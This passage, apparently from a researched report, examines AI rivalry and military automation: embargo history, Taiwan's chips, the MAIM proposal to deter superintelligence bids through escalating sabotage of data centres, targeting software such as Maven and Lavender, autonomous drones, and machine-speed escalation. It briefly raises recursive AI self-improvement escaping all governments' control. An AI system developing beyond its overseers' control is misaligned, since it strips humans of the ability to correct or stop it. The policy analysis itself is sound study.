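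Historians dispute how much the embargo mattered and whether Roosevelt meant to impose it. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt had intended to keep some oil flowing and that officials turned the freeze into a complete embargo. Waldo Heinrichs later argued that Roosevelt wanted the pressure, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Some historians think the embargo only hastened a war that was already likely, because Japan's leaders had resolved on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Others stress that Japanese admirals remained reluctant to fight the United States until the oil stopped. Historians also disagree about the talks in November, when the American government considered a three-month truce that would have included some oil, then dropped the idea.

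The case is famous because a war followed, so it is a poor guide to how often embargoes lead to war. From 1949 until the Cold War ended, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet Union without causing a war. But the Soviet economy depended little on Western trade, so Copeland's theory would not have predicted a war.

### Taiwan's chips as a shield or a motive

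Taiwanese politicians often call their chip industry a "silicon shield" against a Chinese invasion. China still buys large numbers of Taiwan's less advanced chips for its phones, cars and electronics exports. An invasion would interrupt this supply and give the United States, whose AI companies rely on TSMC, a strong reason to intervene. China could not restore the supply by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

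American export controls may weaken this shield. If China can't buy the best chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose if a war stops production there. A war might improve its relative position, since Nvidia would lose its main factory while Huawei could keep using SMIC's. In Powell's model, the controls could make the condition for war easier to meet in two ways. They would increase the shift in power that China expects by slowing Chinese AI, and reduce the cost of fighting by ending trade that a war would have interrupted. If that cost fell from 20% to 15% of the benefit, the shift needed to cause a war between very patient states would fall from 25 percentage points to about 18.

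That second effect is probably small. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and China would lose more than chips in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost China nearly 17% of its output in the first year, including the effects of disrupted shipping and sanctions. China also claimed Taiwan long before TSMC opened in 1987, so its main motive has little to do with chips.

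China's position also differs from Japan's in 1941. Japan's fleet used up its oil as it sailed, whereas China's data centres can run the same chips for years, so China faces no date on which its AI must stop. Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for Nvidia's H200 chip, which would be surprising if it were desperate. The military balance around Taiwan has been moving in China's favour for decades, which gives its leaders a reason to wait unless they expect AI to reverse that trend.

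Taiwan also raises a commitment problem because it is a source of power as well as something to bargain over. A state that gives up such territory is weaker in the next negotiation and may have to concede more. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example. Fearon showed that the two sides can still avoid war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War is a greater danger when a single concession changes the balance a lot, and control of Taiwan would be hard to transfer in small steps. TSMC's new factories in Arizona reduce the value of controlling Taiwan, but they also give Americans less reason to defend it.

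The argument that dependence deters China from attacking seems stronger than the argument that cutting it off gives it a reason to attack, but neither has much to do with the sovereignty dispute that is most likely to start a war. Cutting China off would have a much larger effect if Beijing came to believe that a lead in AI would soon let the United States dominate it.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

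A state with that fear might attack the other side's AI projects rather than its territory or armed forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments build a system of deterrence around this threat. The system is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

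Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sole control of superintelligence would let a state overpower its rivals, perhaps even by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can already make credible threats of sabotage, and that governments should make this deterrence more stable.

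The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on the rival's project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If the project continued, the state would attack more openly, hitting power supplies or cooling, and could later resort to missile strikes on data centres. Governments would put data centres far from cities to limit the danger to civilians. They would also tell each other which activities would provoke an attack, and accept inspections.

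The case for sabotage is clearest against what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that this could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Recursion could also leave every government, including the one that started it, unable to control the result.

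Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability and knowledge of who attacked. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before the project can do any harm, so it needs neither a second strike nor, in Hendrycks and Khoja's view, public attribution of the sabotage. But the state must know how much compute the rival has and what its researchers are doing, and be able to distinguish a data centre that is automating AI research from one that is running chatbots. The rival must also be able to see that its projects are vulnerable.

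### Could a state detect the bid in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress towards superintelligence. They can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report, and the work could be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying may also raise tension, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

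A government that missed a rival's breakthrough might lose its independence, while one that mistook a new cloud computing service for a bid for dominance might attack without cause. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They add that, in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Poor visibility would cause fear even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared sabotage can act on a mistaken report more easily. The argument about time to respond depends on forecasts that nobody has been able to check.

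Research on preventive war supports both sides. Debs and Monteiro argued in 2014 that when a state can clearly see a rival's new weapons programme, the threat of war is enough to stop it. When a state can't tell whether a programme exists, it may attack a rival that has none. They gave the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. MAIM would therefore be much safer with reliable inspections, but states would have to start making threats before inspections were in place.

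### Red lines, compliance and escalation

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* mainly compares AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear red line because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to impose a penalty among the conditions for deterrence. AI research can become more automated gradually, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a leading state could expand its training runs in steps so small that none would seem to justify an attack.

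Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to networks that run American infrastructure, so the vague threat may have deterred an attack but not preparations for one. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to clarify their limits through talks or, if those fail, minor sabotage.

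*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also objects that a state would have little incentive to obey, because giving in would mean losing its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. If sabotage worked 70% of the time, a defiant state would still have a 30% chance of success, while an obedient one would have none. The threat would deter only if defiance brought further dangers, such as a risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods of research.

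That protection could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that history supports the warning. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran rebuilt and moved some of its enrichment into a plant under a mountain. In June 2025 the United States attacked that plant with its largest conventional bombs. Unlike China or the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

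Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This would be difficult because the security that keeps out a foreign government also keeps out criminals and terrorists who want to steal a dangerous model.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack and, if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's guesses. They also imply a chance of about 17% that China would cause such a delay and the United States would not back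 down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war.

Some of the critics at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather reduce the fear that drives the sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. If a country could withstand its rival's first advances in AI, it would have less to fear from coming second, and the shift in power might be too small to lead to war under Powell's condition. Frelinger and Mueller would also make the AI industry itself harder to disrupt, whereas MAIM relies on data centres remaining easy to damage.

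## What militaries have automated so far

Armed forces already use AI for jobs such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, ranking possible targets and steering a drone over its last few hundred metres. These jobs are narrower than what would be expected of the superintelligence that MAIM is meant to prevent, which does not exist yet. Machines now do some of the work at nearly every stage of an attack. It is harder to establish how much people still decide, because most of the evidence comes from officers, ministries and companies describing their own systems.

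| Stage of an attack | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scan drone video and satellite images | Check what the software flags |
| Identification | Label an object, or rate a person as a likely militant | Confirm or correct the label |
| Choice of target | Rank targets and match them with weapons | Choose from the list |
| Approval | Usually nothing, though some missile defences fire unless a person stops them | Authorise the attack |
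| Strike | Steer some drones to the target; a few weapons also search for one | Fly most drones by remote control |
| Damage assessment | Collect images of the target afterwards | Judge whether the attack worked |

### Finding targets with Maven

The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed public account. It cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000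 analysts.

Maven puts data from many sensors on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user can then compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

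Maven also includes large language models, and until recently Anthropic's Claude was the only one. Analysts can question the models in ordinary English or have them look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven and Claude may also have suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of importance. Unnamed sources told *The Washington Post* that they had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI but has not named the systems.

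### How much faster the software is

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. That is doubtful, because in March 2003 General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American-led forces would hit several hundred targets in the opening hours of their main air attack on Iraq. Planners can also choose fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, so the number of strikes on the first day is a poor measure of how fast they found the targets.

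The pace then fell. The table's later figures come from DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Al-Monitor (2026) and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| First 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| After three weeks | | 300 to 500 |
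| First 41 days | More than 13,000 | About 320 |

Maven presumably did not get slower during the war, so the number of strikes must have depended more on how many targets remained and how many aircraft and weapons were available than on Maven's speed. On the twelfth day President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target".

A better measure is the number of people needed for a given amount of targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven used about 20 people to match the performance of the unit that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The result is impressive, but the corps was not under fire or being fed false information, and the comparison depends on which staff one counts.

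Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could turn work that "used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". An unnamed American intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold speedup. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. Neither Cooper nor the official published measurements. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran.

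Even if these claims are right, they apply only to parts of an attack. Suppose it takes five hours to find a target and match it with a weapon, and another hour for officers to approve the attack and an aircraft to arrive. Making the first part 50 times faster cuts it to six minutes, but the whole attack still takes 66 minutes, which is only about five times faster than before. Approval and flight now take up most of that time, so an impatient commander will want to shorten them next.

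### Recommending buildings and people in Gaza

Israel's army used software in Gaza to recommend buildings and, according to some of its own officers, people as targets. One system, the Gospel, suggests buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, while analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. That would be more than 700 times the earlier rate. Kochavi did not say how many of the new targets were as valuable as the old ones, and an army can always find more targets by accepting less important ones.

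The evidence on automated targeting of people comes mainly from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used surveillance data, such as whether someone changed phones often or shared a chat group with a known militant. Officers decided how high a score made someone a target, and lowering that threshold produced a longer list with more mistakes.

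The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

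The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main points and several described their own work. Only the army's records could settle how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected, and the army has not released them.

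### Who approves the attack

American commanders insist that people approve every strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said during the Iran war. The Pentagon has not published how often its officers rejected Maven's suggestions or how long they spent on each one. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long each review took, because many officers work at once and could have approved some targets long before the war.

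On the war's first day, a strike destroyed a primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. There is no public proof that AI suggested the school as a target, and an out-of-date map could cause the same mistake without AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that some targeting specialists think more automation would help prevent such mistakes, for instance by checking every target against public maps.

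### Weapons that finish the attack themselves

Missile defences have automated the approval to fire because their crews have so little time. A ship's radar first detects a missile skimming the waves when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in less than 90 seconds, and the fastest types take about 30. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away arrives in less than half a second, so Israel's Trophy system detects and destroys it without waiting for the crew. The targets of these defences move in a recognisable way close to whatever is being protected, so identifying them is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian.

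In Ukraine, the main reason for automation is jamming. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low and close to an enemy jammer. With automatic guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the image of that vehicle and steers the drone into it. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

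Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, Ukraine would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Her figures rest largely on what Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told her, and results vary with weather, camouflage and pilot skill. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but human pilots still steer most of them.

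Russia may have gone further with the V2U, the attack drone in which Ukraine found an Nvidia module. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian engineers could learn from wreckage what the drone can do, but not how often Russia lets it attack without a person choosing the target. Weapons that select their own targets are older than modern AI. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Radars are easy to find because they broadcast radio signals.

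Armies can get around jamming without making their drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine fly thousands of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often for 10 or 20 kilometres. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot can stay in control until impact, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

### Checking the damage

Armies have automated damage assessment least. Maven's users can call up images of a target after a strike, but an analyst still has to judge whether a collapsed roof means that the people or equipment below are gone. Ukraine's drone units upload video of their hits to earn points, which they exchange for more drones, and military staff check the video before awarding the points. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army skipped this stage in Gaza after attacks on low-ranking suspects. When software finds targets faster than people can check the results of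 strikes, the army may fail to notice the software's mistakes.

### The American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012 and the Biden administration revised in January 2023. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies from a weapon's design to its use. Developers must design weapons so that the people using them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must test the weapons under realistic conditions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

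The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon once stated that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense concluded in 2023 that either no weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. The department still discloses little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

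On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so the committees may learn of one before the public does. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' room for judgement.

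Separate guidance on choosing targets has already changed. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true because the doctrine's chapter on AI is about the future, but together they suggest that current practice may change.

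### New commands and programmes

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command, led by a four-star officer, would supply drones and robots to all the American armed services. Each service would also set up its own branch of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). As with the Pentagon's budget for autonomy, the name covers more than autonomous technology, because many of the drones will have human pilots.

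The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. The Pentagon is supposed to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, and support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate some of his existing powers, according to the memo. Maven has firmer support. The Pentagon decided in March to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line, and has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027.

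Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps with everything from reconnaissance to command. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as "on the horizon". Some officers have predicted that people will eventually be unable to keep up with the fighting and will have to leave many decisions to machines. Chinese leaders also have a domestic reason to want such machines, because they have complained for years that many of their officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions under pressure.

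It is unclear how much of this China has put into service. It displayed large unmanned submarines, combat drones and robot "wolves" at a parade in September 2025, but that did not show whether the machines can operate alone. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no combat evidence like that from Iran, Gaza or Ukraine. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that Chinese specialists worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust.

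Russia's programmes have changed with its battlefield experience. In Syria in 2018, its remotely controlled Uran-9 combat robot lost contact with its operators at least 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for more than an hour. Since then, Russia has put more effort into small drones that can keep working when they lose contact. It formed a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025, more than a year after Ukraine did.

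### Competition as a reason to hurry

American officials cite rivals as a reason to automate faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, Trump wrote that competitors were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment but kept testing requirements. The new targeting doctrine goes further, suggesting that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

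In January 2026 Hegseth described military AI as a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that the AI does not quite do what its users want. Companies encourage this view. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software for speeding up attacks, says that cutting the time for an attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

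It is harder to show that rivalry has weakened testing. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps staff apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts. But the survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and does not show that competition with China caused the gaps.

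Hegseth also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. He said the cut would save money and remove duplication. A government can weaken testing for reasons that have little to do with an arms race, as the V-22's managers did when a funding deadline approached.

In September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Approvers can let troops use a system before all the paperwork is complete if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The case for haste is strong because an Iranian drone had killed American troops in Kuwait earlier in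 the year. It would be much weaker for a weapon meant to attack people, where a delay may do little harm and a mistake could kill civilians.

### When commanders and companies have resisted

Commanders have sometimes reduced automation after it went wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Commanders then ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire unless a person took an extra step. Less than two weeks later a crew took its launchers off standby while the system was in automatic mode, and the system shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The extra step gave crews more control but did not ensure that they understood what the system would do.

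Failed tests can also slow a programme. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it. The Pentagon paused a contract with one of the companies supplying software for the boats, even though rivalry with China was a major reason for buying them.

The most public resistance has come from a company, Anthropic, which refused in early 2026 to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude because that would have removed the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

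Trump's June memorandum also told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or restrict AI that American forces depend on. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. As long as the Pentagon has several capable suppliers, one company's refusal will probably delay a military use of AI without preventing it.

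## How machine speed shortens decisions and spreads mistakes

The faster militaries can act, the less time people have to notice and stop a mistake. But militaries were competing over speed long before AI, so part of the danger is familiar.

### Days, minutes and seconds

In 1914 the armies of continental Europe needed trains to carry millions of men to the front, and a country that mobilised late risked an attack before its army was ready. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which needed longer to assemble its troops. French loans were paying for railways that would speed up Russia's mobilisation, so German generals feared that their plan would stop working within a few years.

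Mobilising by rail still left leaders time to change their minds. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and ordered it again the next day. On 1 August the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke said it was too late to change the plan. A former head of the army's railway section later argued in a book that the trains could have managed it, so Germany's leaders may have kept to the timetable partly because they believed they had to. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the war on such timetables, but most historians now give more weight to what the governments wanted.

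| Race | Decision | Time available | What could give people more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation, 1914 | Whether to call up the army | Days | More flexible railway plans |
| Nuclear missiles | Whether to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive | Minutes | Submarines and other forces that would survive a first strike |
| Automated defences | Whether to fire at an incoming missile | Seconds | Sensors that see further, armour, decoys |

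An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less than 15. The superpowers relied on second-strike forces such as submarines to give their leaders time to decide, and never agreed to slow their missiles down.

For decades, warships have carried weapons that fire without human approval, but automation could now speed up thousands of small decisions that leaders may hear about only afterwards. In 1914 and during the Cold War, the time pressure fell mainly on one enormous decision, which an emperor or a president had to make. With automation, a government's drones and ships might kill people in the first minute, even if its leaders take a week to decide whether to go to war.

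### Keeping up with a faster rival

The answer to Robert Work's question about a rival with faster machines depends partly on how long the rival's weapons take to arrive. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to approve a defensive shot. If a missile is five minutes away, approval takes 7% of the available time. If it is 30 seconds away, approval takes 67% and becomes a serious obstacle. So a rival's faster missiles create more pressure to automate defences than its faster planning software does. Software that chooses targets in seconds doesn't shorten a missile's five-minute flight, so the defender still has that time to respond.

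Faster planning matters more when the target can move. A missile launcher that changes position every 30 minutes is fairly safe from an enemy who needs an hour to find and strike it. If AI cuts that hour to ten minutes, the launcher's crew is under pressure to move more often or fire sooner. Decoys would relieve that pressure without handing any decision to a machine.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that armed forces want effective control over their weapons, which limits how much they will delegate. It also warns that speed could make wars harder to end, because leaders might not be able to keep up with what their forces were doing. In November 1918 the armistice took effect about six hours after the delegates signed it, which gave commanders time to tell their troops. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a ceasefire order, although its makers can limit how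 long it flies.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 30 minutes' warning of an attack and its analysts need 20 minutes to check the data. If AI does that work in five minutes, leaders have 25 minutes to decide instead of ten. But if the attacker also uses AI and shortens the warning to 15 minutes, leaders again have ten.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how valuable extra time can be. When President John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, most of his advisers favoured bombing them. He had nearly a week to deliberate in secret, and chose a naval blockade instead. Later in the crisis, a conciliatory letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, because the US embassy in Moscow had to translate it and send it in sections. Quicker translation and transmission would have helped both men. AI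 is more likely to steady a crisis if governments use it for this kind of work and keep the time it saves for discussion.

### When automated systems answer each other

If two automated systems each answer an attack with 5% more force than they just received, the 100th response will be about 131 times as strong as the first attack.

| Exchanges | Force compared with the first attack | Time at one exchange an hour | Time at one exchange a second |
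|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 10 hours | 10 seconds |
| 50 | 11 times | 50 hours | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 131 times | 100 hours | 100 seconds |

If the escalation took 100 hours, two governments would have about four days to notice it and call each other. If it took 100 seconds, a supervisor who needed a minute to understand the situation would intervene when the force was already about 19 times its original level.

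Richardson's condition for a stable arms race applies here too. If one system answers with 5% more force but the other with 10% less, each full round multiplies the force by 0.945 and the fighting dies down. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed the opposite case on Amazon, where two booksellers' programs were pricing a book about flies. One charged slightly less than its competitor and the other charged about 27% more. Each full round multiplied the prices by more than one, so the book's price climbed to more than $23 million before somebody intervened.

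Missile attacks could not escalate like this for long. If the first attack used one missile, the 100 replies would need about 2,700 more, and an American destroyer carries fewer than 100. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would also take more than five minutes to fly between ships 100 kilometres apart, so 100 exchanges would take over nine hours. An exchange every second is more plausible in cyberspace, where software can be copied without limit, or in jamming. There is no well-documented case of two countries' automated weapons escalating against each other in this way.

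Countries might also retaliate less strongly when they lose machines rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike shortly before it was due, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a crew had died. However, governments may send drones on missions they would consider too risky for pilots, and rivals may be more willing to shoot at them. If each incident were half as likely to escalate but there were three times as many incidents, the total risk of escalation would rise by half.

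### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Financial markets provide the best-known example of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American stock indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

The 2010 flash crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), an investment company started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the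 contracts and soon began selling them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

By 2.45 the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and buyers had almost disappeared. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The crash ended even though the original program kept selling for several minutes after the pause.

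The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2.40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. In June regulators approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

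Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 flash crash but made it worse. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he never meant to carry out, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. It is unclear how much he contributed to the crash. An enemy could use the same trick against automated weapons, feeding them false signals to provoke a reaction.

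War differs from the crash in several ways. An exchange can stop all its traders at once and cancel their trades, but no authority can stop two armies or undo the deaths they cause. Prices also recovered because nothing had happened to the companies, and buyers could see that the shares were cheap. After the crash, advisers to the regulators said that a five-second pause in trading might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In a war there would nearly always be important news, because the fighting would have done real damage, such as sinking a ship.

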